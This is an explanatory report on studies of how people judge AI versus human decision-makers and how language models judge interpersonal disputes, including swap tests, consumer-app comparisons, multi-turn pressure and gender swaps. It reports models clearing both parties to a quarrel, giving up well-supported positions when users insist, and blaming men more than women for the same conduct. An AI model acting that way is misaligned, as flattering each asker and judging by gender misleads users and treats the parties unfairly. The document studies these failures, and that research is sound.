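In the first of two experiments, 1,710 participants each read one of three cases about a man named John Smith. He sought a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, asked for bail after a drug arrest, or awaited sentencing for a bank robbery during which a teller died of a heart attack. The decision went against him in all three cases. The vignettes described both the human and the algorithmic decision-maker as highly competent, and participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

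The algorithm's procedure scored 0.47 points lower than the human's. Chen and colleagues thought the gap might be larger for sentencing, which requires moral judgement, than for deciding whether a lens is smudged, but they found no significant difference between the cases. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points.

Other features of the procedure had comparable effects. In the second experiment, giving John a hearing raised the fairness score by 0.29 points, and so did making the decision interpretable, so that anyone could follow how much each factor had counted. Both changes helped the algorithm about as much as the human, even though a hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed John's words. Participants rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither.

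Chen and colleagues also examined why the human seemed fairer. Perceived accuracy accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, whether the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and whether John felt he had a voice for 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that can't be verified from the data, but they suggest that people's doubts about AI judges are largely about competence, which could change as the technology improves.

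### Consistency or empathy

Empathy has a larger role in the Swiss survey reported in *Heartless Rulez!*. In it, 793 university students judged whether it was permissible for an AI to decide, without human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The descriptions of the AI varied in whether it always reached the same decision when the same events had occurred, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim.

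Both consistency and empathy made the AI more acceptable, but empathy had the larger effect on average. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large for people who value social contact and solidarity as for people who value these less. Among the least socially oriented students, the two mattered about equally.

The Swiss survey doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, who asked why a human judge seems fairer than an algorithm. The survey asked what would make an AI judge more acceptable and included no human judge for comparison. Most of the students rated all four versions, which may have made the contrast between an empathetic and an unempathetic AI obvious. But the result complicates Choi and Chao's explanation, because people may be glad that an AI has no feelings when they suspect bias but troubled by it when the case depends on what someone felt.

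### Dividing real money

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by Robots*, studied who people want to redistribute income they have earned. Pairs of participants won tokens through a coin toss, a counting exercise and an intelligence-test puzzle. A decision-maker could then redistribute the tokens between them, and participants later exchanged their tokens for euros. The choice of decision-maker therefore had small but real consequences, unlike the choices about jobs and loans.

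Each participant could choose an algorithm or a human to decide. The human was an anonymous third person with no stake in the result. The algorithm based its decisions on decisions people had made in an earlier study. In some versions of the experiment, the human also learned which painting each participant preferred, and so could favour someone with similar taste.

More than 60% of participants chose the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer a human unless the human might be biased, but about as many chose the algorithm when bias was impossible, so a wish for impartiality doesn't seem to explain the choice. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they hoped a person would recognise what they deserved.

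Participants were nevertheless slightly more satisfied with decisions made by humans, whatever the decision was. Divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness displeased them most. They tolerated divisions they disagreed with if they could see the principle behind them, such as equal shares or reward for effort. Chen and colleagues' participants similarly valued interpretable decisions.

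Together with the hiring results, these results suggest that people's choices depend on whether they have a chance to influence the human. A job applicant can try to impress a manager, but Chugunova and Luhan's participants had no way to win over the anonymous stranger, so they gave up little by choosing the algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by letting participants speak to the stranger first.

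### Political messages

Experiments on political information have similarly mixed results. In four studies with 2,061 participants, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people saw AI as a less biased source of political messages than a human. But in a conjoint study, which randomly varies the features of the options people evaluate, 2,011 respondents rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from outlets on the opposing political side.

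The two results are compatible if people compare the AI with different human sources. An AI may seem less biased than a person who argues for the other side but less welcome than a news outlet the reader already trusts. Similarly, Ines could think the chatbot is fairer than Tom's brother but still prefer to hear from her best friend.

### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute their disagreement to any single cause.

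| Experiment | Participant's position | Human alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, first experiment | Applicant, before the decision | Experienced manager | AI more impartial, human preferred |
| Hiring, admissions and loans | Applicant, before the decision | Openly biased person | Choice depended on whom the bias favoured |
| Choi and Chao | Usually a party to a workplace case | HR manager | AI fairer after a loss |
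| Chen and colleagues | Observer of someone else's loss | Highly competent judge | Human fairer |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Earner with money at stake | Anonymous stranger | AI preferred, human decisions slightly more satisfying |

Choi and Chao's results are the hardest to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, since both studies asked about fairness after a loss. One likely reason for the difference is that the studies measured different things. Two of the three items in Choi and Chao's fairness score were about lack of bias and impartiality, on which people tend to rate machines highly. Chen and colleagues asked whether the procedure was fair, which could also make people think of accuracy, thoroughness and the chance to be heard.

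Choi and Chao's data contain some evidence for this. Answers to the three items agreed closely in their first two experiments (about 0.9 on a standard measure) but less closely in the two largest (about 0.7). Some people evidently gave different answers about whether the decision-maker was fair and whether it was unbiased. Adding the two answers together may hide a pattern in which people think an AI is less biased but not much fairer.

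Whether the decision affects the participant personally may also matter. Someone who has lost a bonus has a reason to suspect the manager of favouritism, and has less reason after learning that an AI made the decision. An observer of John Smith's case has lost nothing and may think more about whether a machine should have that much power over a person.

The kind of outcome at stake could explain other conflicting findings. Choi and Chao discuss earlier research in which applicants reacted better to an acceptance from a human than from an algorithm, but not to a rejection. They suggest that the applicants hoped to gain something new, whereas their own participants already belonged to an organisation and could lose their standing in it. People hoping for a gain might notice who decided when the news is good, and people fearing a loss might notice when it is bad. A quarrel between partners is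 usually closer to the second situation, because both could lose the relationship.

Perceived fairness also depends on the task. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found mixed results. Participants in one experiment on university admissions thought algorithms were fairer than humans, and other studies found no difference. But people considered humans fairer at tasks that seem to require human skills, such as intuition and subjective judgement. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes research on essay grading in which students had less confidence in their marks after learning that an AI had awarded them, even though they couldn't reliably tell who had done the grading.

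Practical advantages can also outweigh concerns about fairness. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey of about 4,000 people on decisions about a gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. Researchers assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, told them the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and asked whether they wanted to switch. According to *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law article on such choices, consumers preferred algorithms in a range of scenarios, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their preferences. People may likewise take a personal dispute to a chatbot because it is free and answers at once.

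### From offices and courts to quarrels at home

None of these experiments concerned a quarrel between partners, relatives or friends, and Choi and Chao list family disputes among the situations that still need testing. Their dispute between colleagues comes closest, because the two people know each other and disagree about what each deserves. But participants in the first two experiments read that the AI would consider similar past incidents, company policy and both parties' previous behaviour at work, which is information a chatbot usually lacks. Those who thought the AI fair may have been responding partly to that description.

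In most of these experiments, the AI could also impose its decision, such as awarding a bonus, refusing bail or dismissing an employee, whereas Ines is free to ignore the chatbot's verdict. The systematic review found that people who have some control over the outcome consider algorithms fairer, so Ines may consider her chatbot fairer than a robot judge.

These experiments represent Tom's position least well. In Choi and Chao's vignettes, an employer brought in the AI under a procedure that applied to everyone, whereas Ines chose the chatbot, told it her side of the quarrel and brought back the answer. Tom might accept an unfavourable verdict from a chatbot more readily than the same verdict from Ines's sister, who he knows dislikes him. He might just as easily dismiss it as Ines's opinion repeated by a chatbot. Changing the label from "human" to "AI" can't show which reaction is more likely,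 because that depends on who asked and what they left out.

Most quarrels are subjective, which probably makes people less willing to let a machine judge them, as the negative machine heuristic would predict. However, the human alternatives are often friends and relatives with known loyalties, which makes a machine more appealing. In the hiring experiments, telling people about a human's bias changed their choices considerably, but the direction depended on whom the bias helped. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect a general preference for AI in personal disputes, but they suggest that the partner with fewer sympathetic friends will find it more attractive.

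Attributing a decision to an AI instead of a human changed fairness ratings by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, upwards in some experiments and downwards in others. Winning or losing the workplace disputes changed them by about one to two points. If quarrels at home are similar, Ines's opinion of the chatbot's fairness will depend more on whether it agrees with her than on its being a machine.

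## Tests of whether models favour the person telling the story

Changing the label on a decision shows what people expect of a machine, but not how the machine would decide. To test whether a model favours the person telling the story, researchers give it the same dispute as told by each party and check whether its two verdicts are consistent. They now run this swap test on large collections of disputes.

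### Why the crowd's verdict was not enough

Earlier tests compared models' judgments with those of the Reddit forum AITA. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster (YTA) and 2,000 where it had cleared the poster (NTA). On average, the models cleared 42% of the people the forum had blamed. One of these people had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because a park had no bins. The top commenter said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

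GPT-4o may have been favouring the poster, or it may apply a laxer standard to litter than the forum does. Comparing its verdicts with the crowd's can't distinguish between these explanations. The same group therefore added a swap test to the current version of its work, a set of tests called *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster, used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, and asked models to answer both versions with only "YTA" or "NTA".

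A model with unusual standards can still apply them to both versions of a story. It might side with the person the forum blamed, but it should then do so whoever tells the story.

### One dinner, two tellings

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example from these pairs. In one version, a 15-year-old asks whether they were wrong to get mad at their mother for going to a sports bar for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with her coworkers before making dinner for her child and the child's cousin. Each question has two possible answers, so the pair has four possible results.

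| | Mother's telling: she is at fault (YTA) | Mother's telling: she is not at fault (NTA) |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager's telling: teenager is not at fault (NTA) | Consistent for the teenager | Each teller cleared |
| Teenager's telling: teenager is at fault (YTA) | Each teller blamed | Consistent for the mother |

In the example, both answers were NTA. The teenager would read that the anger was justified, and the mother would read that she had done nothing to deserve it. Moral sycophancy is telling each party to a dispute, when they ask, that they are not in the wrong.

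The published score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both tellers. A model that always answered NTA would score 100%, and one that always answered YTA would score 0%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, because it would clear each teller half the time.

A model could therefore get a low score without being impartial, for example by blaming everybody who asks or by always siding with parents against their children. The score measures one specific failure, and a full assessment would need the figures for all four results.

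### Results for eleven models

The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested cleared both tellers in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. The other seven, which anyone can download, ranged from 49% to 68%. Greater size didn't help much, since the rate was 68% for the smallest Llama model and 67% for the largest.

In one pair, a mother arguing with her daughter about birth control told her she was young and stupid and knew nothing. The daughter later refused to help her. Gemini blamed the mother in both versions, whereas GPT-4o cleared whichever of them was asking.

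The researchers also let the models reply at length. In 60% of pairs, the replies validated both tellers' emotions, for example by calling their feelings understandable. In 76%, they accepted both tellers' framing of the situation without question. These figures are less certain than those for the one-word verdicts because another language model, GPT-4o, classified the replies.

### The same model in an app and through developer access

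Most researchers test models through a developer interface, which lets a program send text to the model directly. Ordinary users open a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory of past conversations. Klem and Peters cite a review by Peters and Piedrahita in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on developer interfaces.

In spring 2026, Klem and Peters put 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs to four models to find out whether this matters. They asked each question once through developer access and three times on the consumer website, each time in a new conversation.

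| Model | Both tellers cleared, developer access | Both tellers cleared, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The consumer versions of three models cleared both tellers considerably more often. The largest increase was 24.2 percentage points, for ChatGPT. DeepSeek's rate fell by even more. Random variation is unlikely to explain these gaps, because when the researchers repeated the test on the websites, all three runs agreed for 91.4% of the combinations of model and pair.

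Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm and supportive, which could make them more lenient, but they point out that they can't identify the cause with their study design. They also suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony might favour consistent judgements from DeepSeek, but culture alone can't explain why one company's model behaved so differently through two interfaces.

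The consumer figures are the relevant ones for someone like Ines, because they measure the version she uses. A published rate measured through developer access could make ChatGPT look half as lenient as its consumer version, or DeepSeek twice as lenient.

### Retelling one person's side

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept to one party's side of each dispute and changed how it was told, whereas a swap test changes who is speaking. Changing the point of view altered far more verdicts than trivial edits. Trivial edits changed about as many verdicts as asking the same question again, which changed 4% to 13%, depending on the model.

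The point-of-view edits took two forms. Retelling the story in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", changed 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon, so that the question became "Am I at fault?", changed 21.3%. Of the four models, GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts least often under these edits (17.2%) and Qwen 2.5 most often (30.2%).

In the third-person version, models less often blamed only one party, whether the narrator or the other person, and more often blamed everyone or no one. If they simply favoured whoever says "I", they should have blamed the narrator more in this version. These results are better evidence that the verdicts are unstable than that they favour the narrator.

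The researchers also added short statements meant to influence the model. When narrators said that other people thought they were wrong, the share of verdicts against them rose by 4.3 percentage points. Statements in which narrators defended themselves often backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

In one case, a man whose girlfriend got severe anxiety from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models initially found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him paternalistic.

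A model that simply flattered its user would have been more likely to agree with him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. The average effects are small, but they mean Ines might do worse by insisting on her innocence than by asking an open question, even if she reported the same facts.

### Asking for help instead of a verdict

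The wording of the request mattered more than the wording of the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 1,200 original and edited dilemmas, divided equally among four kinds of verdict. Their standard request asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. They compared it with three alternatives. One asked for the explanation first, one put the same instructions in a separate message that developers use to configure a chatbot, and one gave only the story, without instructions.

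Three ways of asking models for a verdict produced the same answer in only 35.7% of cases. Much of the disagreement seems to come from presenting the story without instructions. On unedited stories, any two structured requests led to different verdicts 22–28% of the time, while a structured request and the story alone did so 51–55% of the time.

Changing the request also tended to shift verdicts in the narrator's favour. With the standard request, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases, but this fell to 9.2% when they received only the story. Some of the drop occurred because the models stopped giving verdicts, as they did for 21% of the unedited stories. Across all the changes of request, however, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 moved the other way.

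A person upset about a quarrel is more likely to describe what happened than to ask for one of five labels, so tests that require a label probably overstate how often a chatbot would tell Ines she was wrong. The size of the drop in free-form replies is somewhat uncertain, because another model had to sort those replies into categories.

Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in this part of the study. Models more often checked or reconsidered their first view in their written reasoning about the disputes on which verdicts varied most.

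### When the conversation continues

Swap tests usually stop after the model's first answer, but people often reply to it. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected 300 romantic problems from social media and worded each in eight ways. They gave the resulting 2,400 prompts to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked "Are you sure?" after each answer.

Human raters recorded whether each reply challenged the user. Averaged over the eight wordings, GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in about 22% of its first replies and 17% of its second, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in about 34% of both. GPT-5 Mini generally gave less reassurance after the follow-up, but it accepted the user's premises more often in seven of the eight wordings. Whether the user phrased the problem as a question, a statement or a command made no systematic difference.

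The low rates don't prove that the models were too lenient, since some of the problems gave them little to challenge. One user, for example, felt that their partner had become distant. The researchers also limited replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which left little space for criticism. Half of the prompts were "flipped", but this only made the same speaker surer of being right, so the study doesn't show how the models would have answered the partner.

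Longer conversations put more pressure on a model. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user exchange ten messages with each of eight models, including several released later than those in the swap tests. To explain their scoring, they give the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The model should acknowledge the team lead's frustration but not treat the suspicion as fact.

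With ordinary instructions, the share of conversations containing sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 42.3%. Models most often failed by giving up a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of only the first reply would miss them. Failures were most frequent in conversations about family and friends.

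The researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one, so these percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. They also can't be compared directly with swap-test scores, because only one party to each dispute spoke to the model. They do show that newer models still give in to an insistent user.

### Guessing what the other person meant

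Ines may want to know what the deleted message meant more than she wants a verdict. Tom could have deleted it out of guilt, to avoid a row or to protect someone else's privacy, and a model can't tell which from her account alone. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested how models handle this kind of uncertainty. They wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous behaviour by dates, teachers, managers and friends, and collected 72 responses from versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

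Only nine responses left the question open. Most of the others expressed some doubt but still favoured one interpretation, or recommended an action that made sense only under one interpretation. When one user described a date who had laughed all evening but left without mentioning meeting again, Gemini's response described "a strong possibility" that she was interested.

Responses developed the user's own interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models were those available in March 2025, and the instructions asked them to help interpret the situation. One researcher coded all the responses. The study is most useful for identifying a problem that a swap test would miss, which is that a chatbot could give Ines and Tom consistent verdicts and still be guessing why he deleted the message.

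### Why models might clear whoever is telling the story

The usual explanation for models favouring the person telling the story is that training on human ratings amplifies a preference for agreeable answers. Cheng and colleagues looked for this preference in existing ratings. Across three collections containing 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the answers raters preferred contained emotional validation, compared with 33% of those they rejected. Preferred answers were also more often indirect (58% compared with 54%). A fourth collection showed the same pattern.

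The gaps are small, and raters did not favour answers that accepted the user's framing. This weakens the explanation based on ratings, because accepting both tellers' framing was the most common failure in the longer replies. The ratings seem to explain a comforting tone better than a failure to question the story.

ELEPHANT helps to separate the two with another test, which rewrote the prompts in the third person so that the person asking was no longer a character in the story. This greatly reduced the comforting language, with GPT-4o validating both sides in 29% of pairs, down from 69%. But the one-word verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and the largest Llama model did so in 68%, up from 67%.

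These models seem to have comforted the user but based their verdicts mainly on the account they were given. A rewritten story still contains one party's selection of facts and excuses. One-sided accounts also sway people, including the students in Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's study who read only one side's arguments. A model may clear both the teenager and the mother partly because each story makes a good case for its teller.

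Training for warmth is another proposed cause. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This would fit the higher rates on three of the four consumer websites, if those websites instruct the models to be warm, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's lower rate.

Warmth can also be separated from agreement to some extent. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to be both firm and proportionately warm, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 24.9% without the model becoming colder. The researchers had adjusted the instructions to suit their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

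Models might also favour the narrator because they have learned from material like AITA that narrators are usually in the right, rather than because of a tendency to please users. AITA readers clear most posters, and the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested similarly blamed the other person in 55.6% of the original posts. A model that had learned this pattern would clear many narrators whichever side they were on. None of these studies tests this explanation separately.

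### Two tellings, two sets of facts

A swap test assumes that both stories describe the same dispute, but their details never match exactly. The teenager's question mentions drinks at a sports bar, while the mother's mentions a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A fair judge might therefore be stricter with the mother after reading the teenager's version than after reading her own.

In a five-week project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited ELEPHANT for this problem and found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Differences in the facts therefore explain part of the result but probably not most of it.

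Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, cleared both tellers in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for the older V3. Reasoning may reduce moral sycophancy, even if verdicts still shift when the request changes.

On the other hand, the test may understate how often two real people would come away with conflicting verdicts. GPT-4o rewrote the second story from the first, so both drew on the same information, which makes favouritism easier to isolate. In a real quarrel, Ines and Tom would each leave things out, and Tom knows about the funeral.

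### No room for "nobody is at fault"

The forced choice between YTA and NTA can also cause a consistent judgement to count as moral sycophancy. A model might judge that the mother was entitled to a night out and that the teenager was entitled to be annoyed. It would then answer NTA in both versions, because that is the closest available answer. If it judged that both were at fault, it would answer YTA twice, which does not count as sycophancy.

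Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing conflicts in which the forum had taken a side. They argue that people would back only one party in these conflicts, whatever their moral norms. But the forum's readers voted only on the original stories, not the rewritten ones, and some of those who supported the teenager might have cleared the mother if they had read only her version. Giving the two versions to separate groups of people would show how much of the models' leniency is specific to models.

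Allowing more answers would help, but it would also add noise, because the models are least steady on the no-fault verdict that the forced choice leaves out. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time when the researchers edited the story, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person.

### Counting kindness as bias

In the most detailed criticism of ELEPHANT, Pulipaka and colleagues argue that its scorers for longer replies treat any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. A reply that opened with "I can see why that hurt" and then told Ines she was wrong would therefore count against the model.

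To test this, the researchers created pairs of replies that were equally warm but reached opposite conclusions. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged both replies. The framing scorer could tell the two replies apart, but it also flagged many correct replies when their style varied. The researchers then wrote replies to score as low as possible on sycophancy. These passed ELEPHANT's tests, but most ignored or dismissed what the user had shared.

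Klem and Peters compared the automatic scorer with two human raters. The scorer classified 53% of a sample of replies as accepting the user's framing, whereas the human raters put the figure at 31% and 36%. Cheng and colleagues had reported much closer agreement between the scorer and their own raters. The difference is a reason to be cautious about comparisons that depend on such scorers, including the finding that models left both tellers' framing unquestioned in 76% of pairs.

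This criticism doesn't apply to the one-word swap test, which Pulipaka and colleagues explicitly exclude. "NTA" has no tone to misread, and comparing the two answers doesn't require another model to interpret them.

### How much of the result survives

Flaws in the stories can't explain why models differ so much on the same pairs. Through developer access, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both tellers in 11.1% of pairs, while DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3%. If most pairs gave a reasonable judge good grounds to clear both, Gemini should have done so often. DeepSeek's figure also means that it cleared at least 82.3% of the rewritten tellers, whose conduct the forum had judged wrong.

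Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that clears both tellers in 15% or 20% of pairs may be reacting to lost details or judging that nobody was at fault. These explanations are less convincing for scores above 40%, because the forum had taken a side in the conflicts tested. The two consumer websites in that range, ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's, very probably cleared both parties in many disputes where a consistent judge would have had to choose.

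It is less clear why this happens. The third-person results suggest that much of the effect comes from accepting a one-sided story rather than from favouring the person who asks. If so, telling a chatbot to be neutral may not be enough, because it would still lack the other person's account.

Ines could run a version of the test herself by asking Tom to write his account and submitting it in a new conversation as if he were the user. If the chatbot cleared him as well, she would know that its first verdict depended on who told the story. She would still have to read his account to see whether the verdict changed because of the funeral or only because Tom was now telling the story.

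## Tests for bias by gender, group and culture

A chatbot could be unfair to Tom even if it blamed him for the deleted message whether he or Ines told the story, because it might blame him partly for being a man. To test for this kind of bias, researchers change one attribute of one party, such as gender, keep the rest of the dispute the same, and compare how often a model blames that party. Most of these tests concern gender, which almost every account of a quarrel reveals through names, pronouns or words like "wife".

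### Married couples with different names

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) wrote 29 disagreements between married partners about matters such as childcare, money and chores for *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*. In one, a partner wants to invite friends over and the other says they have no time to host. The researchers gave the partners women's, men's or gender-neutral names and asked 13 models who was right, with neither partner as the user.

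All 13 models favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. The published scores, converted into percentage points, imply that GPT-4o sided with a partner about 19 points more often when that partner was a woman and the other was a man than when the genders were reversed. The gap was about 11 points for one version of Llama 2 and 63 for an older OpenAI model.

Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, changed the main character's gender in 908 very short stories. This altered GPT-3.5 Turbo's moral opinion in 24% of them and Llama 3.1 8B's in about 6%, usually in the woman's favour. The researchers chose these stories because they were likely to reveal bias, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary disputes.

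*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) repeated the test with married couples on 12 models. On a scale where 0 means no gap between men and women, the results ranged from 0.13 to 0.63. When the same models wrote emails accepting or rejecting job applicants, the gap was at most 0.03. A model that treats men and women alike in hiring emails may still favour one sex in a marital dispute.

### Whose gender changes the verdict

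Swapping the names of a husband and wife changes both genders at once, so a different verdict could mean that the model excuses women's behaviour or that it judges behaviour more harshly when it affects a woman. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 AITA posts about a conflict with one other person, used GPT-4o to rewrite each in all four gender combinations, and had four models judge the poster.

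| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Share of changes favouring women | Odds of blaming the poster if the poster is a woman | Odds of blaming the poster if the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

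Both effects favoured women, but the other person's gender mattered more than the poster's. In a dispute between Ines and Tom, both effects would favour Ines, whichever of them told the story.

The practical effect is smaller than the odds ratios make it sound. If GPT-5 mini had a 5% chance of blaming a male poster for how he treated a man, multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise that chance to about 33%. But if the chance started at 0.1%, it would stay below 1%, and the models were close to certain about many posts. Across all the comparisons, changing a man to a woman shifted verdicts in women's favour by a net 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Some verdicts changed only because the models don't always judge the same text the same way, but these random changes should favour men as often as women.

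In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted the degree would justify the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, and three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama described his financial concerns as reasonable in the boyfriend version, but in the girlfriend version it wrote that he had put them ahead of her educational goals.

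Llama's verdicts may sometimes have been too lenient on posters who treated men badly. AITA readers had blamed the original poster in 44.3% of the posts where Llama's verdict went against the poster only if the other person was a woman, compared with 17.4% of the posts where its verdict didn't change.

Changing one partner's gender also turns a mixed-sex couple into a same-sex couple, which might itself affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance. The effect of the other person's gender was smaller but still significant in all four models, multiplying the odds of blame by roughly two to four.

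The effect was weaker in family conflicts than in others. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that models seemed to fault the user too often in posts that mentioned a "girlfriend" or "wife", and not often enough in posts that mentioned a "mother" or "husband". They compared different posts rather than versions of the same one, so the conflicts themselves may explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that models may treat a mother differently from a girlfriend, even though both are women.

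### When the user is the one who did wrong

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,298 scenarios in which the user had clearly behaved badly. In one, the user ran an apiary with a partner and had spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each scenario had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The models replied at length.

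In conflicts between partners, the models put all the blame on male users about 23 percentage points more often than on female users. GPT-5.4 did so for 90% of the men and 68% of the women. In public and workplace conflicts, the average gap was only 6 points. The gap tended to narrow as the misconduct became more serious, probably because serious misconduct is harder to explain sympathetically.

In the conflicts between partners, both people's genders changed together, because the man always had a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend. In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changed. The larger gap between partners fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the other person's gender matters more than the user's, although the two sets of conflicts also differ in other ways. Another model scored the replies, and human annotators who didn't know the user's gender agreed with its comparisons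 of full blame 78% of the time.

### Conflicting results

A slant found in older models may be absent or reversed in newer ones. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models from nine companies. In one task, the models guessed whether a girl or a boy had written childlike phrases, such as a remark about a favourite action figure. Earlier GPT models had attributed "boyish" phrases to girls more often than "girlish" phrases to boys. Two of the ten newer models showed the same pattern, three showed the opposite and five showed no significant difference.

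In the second task, models rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Whatever the victim's gender, two other models always strongly disagreed and a third always strongly agreed, so no gender gap could appear. These tasks are very different from judging a quarrel, but the differences between models are a reason to test each one separately.

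Researchers also disagree about whether further training reduces bias. Levy and colleagues found less bias in models with safety training, but those models also differed in many other ways. Si and colleagues compared versions of one small Qwen model and found that training it to follow instructions often made it harsher on men. Having it reason before answering didn't reliably reduce the gender gap either.

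The wording of a question can affect the measured bias. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) found that on a standard test of stereotypes, bias was on average twice as large when the question was negative. Asking a model who is wrong in a dispute might therefore reveal more bias than asking who is right.

Results for people who are neither men nor women depend on how the test identifies them. In Levy and colleagues' study, results for gender-neutral names fell between those for women's and men's names. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) explicitly described people as non-binary. Models were more likely to judge a claim about them to be fair, such as that they deserved a raise for hard work, and less likely when the claim was about a man.

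Models may not have learned their slant from human judgements of equivalent cases. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) found that revealing a poster's gender did not affect AITA's verdict. Male posters received more blame on average, apparently because they described different situations. A model that learned only the association between men and blame could blame a man for something it would excuse in a woman, though the swap tests don't establish that this causes the slant.

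Much less of this evidence is about age, class or ethnicity. Sharma and colleagues left them out because combining them with gender would have required thousands of versions of each post.

### The identity of the person asking

In Levy and colleagues' test, the model judged two strangers for an unidentified user. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that such tests miss bias in how a model treats the person it is talking to. They imagine two users asking for help with a salary negotiation, where the model gives one assertive tactics and the other only hesitant suggestions. Similarly, in a quarrel, a chatbot might tell two women that their partners were wrong but encourage one to confront her partner and the other to keep the peace.

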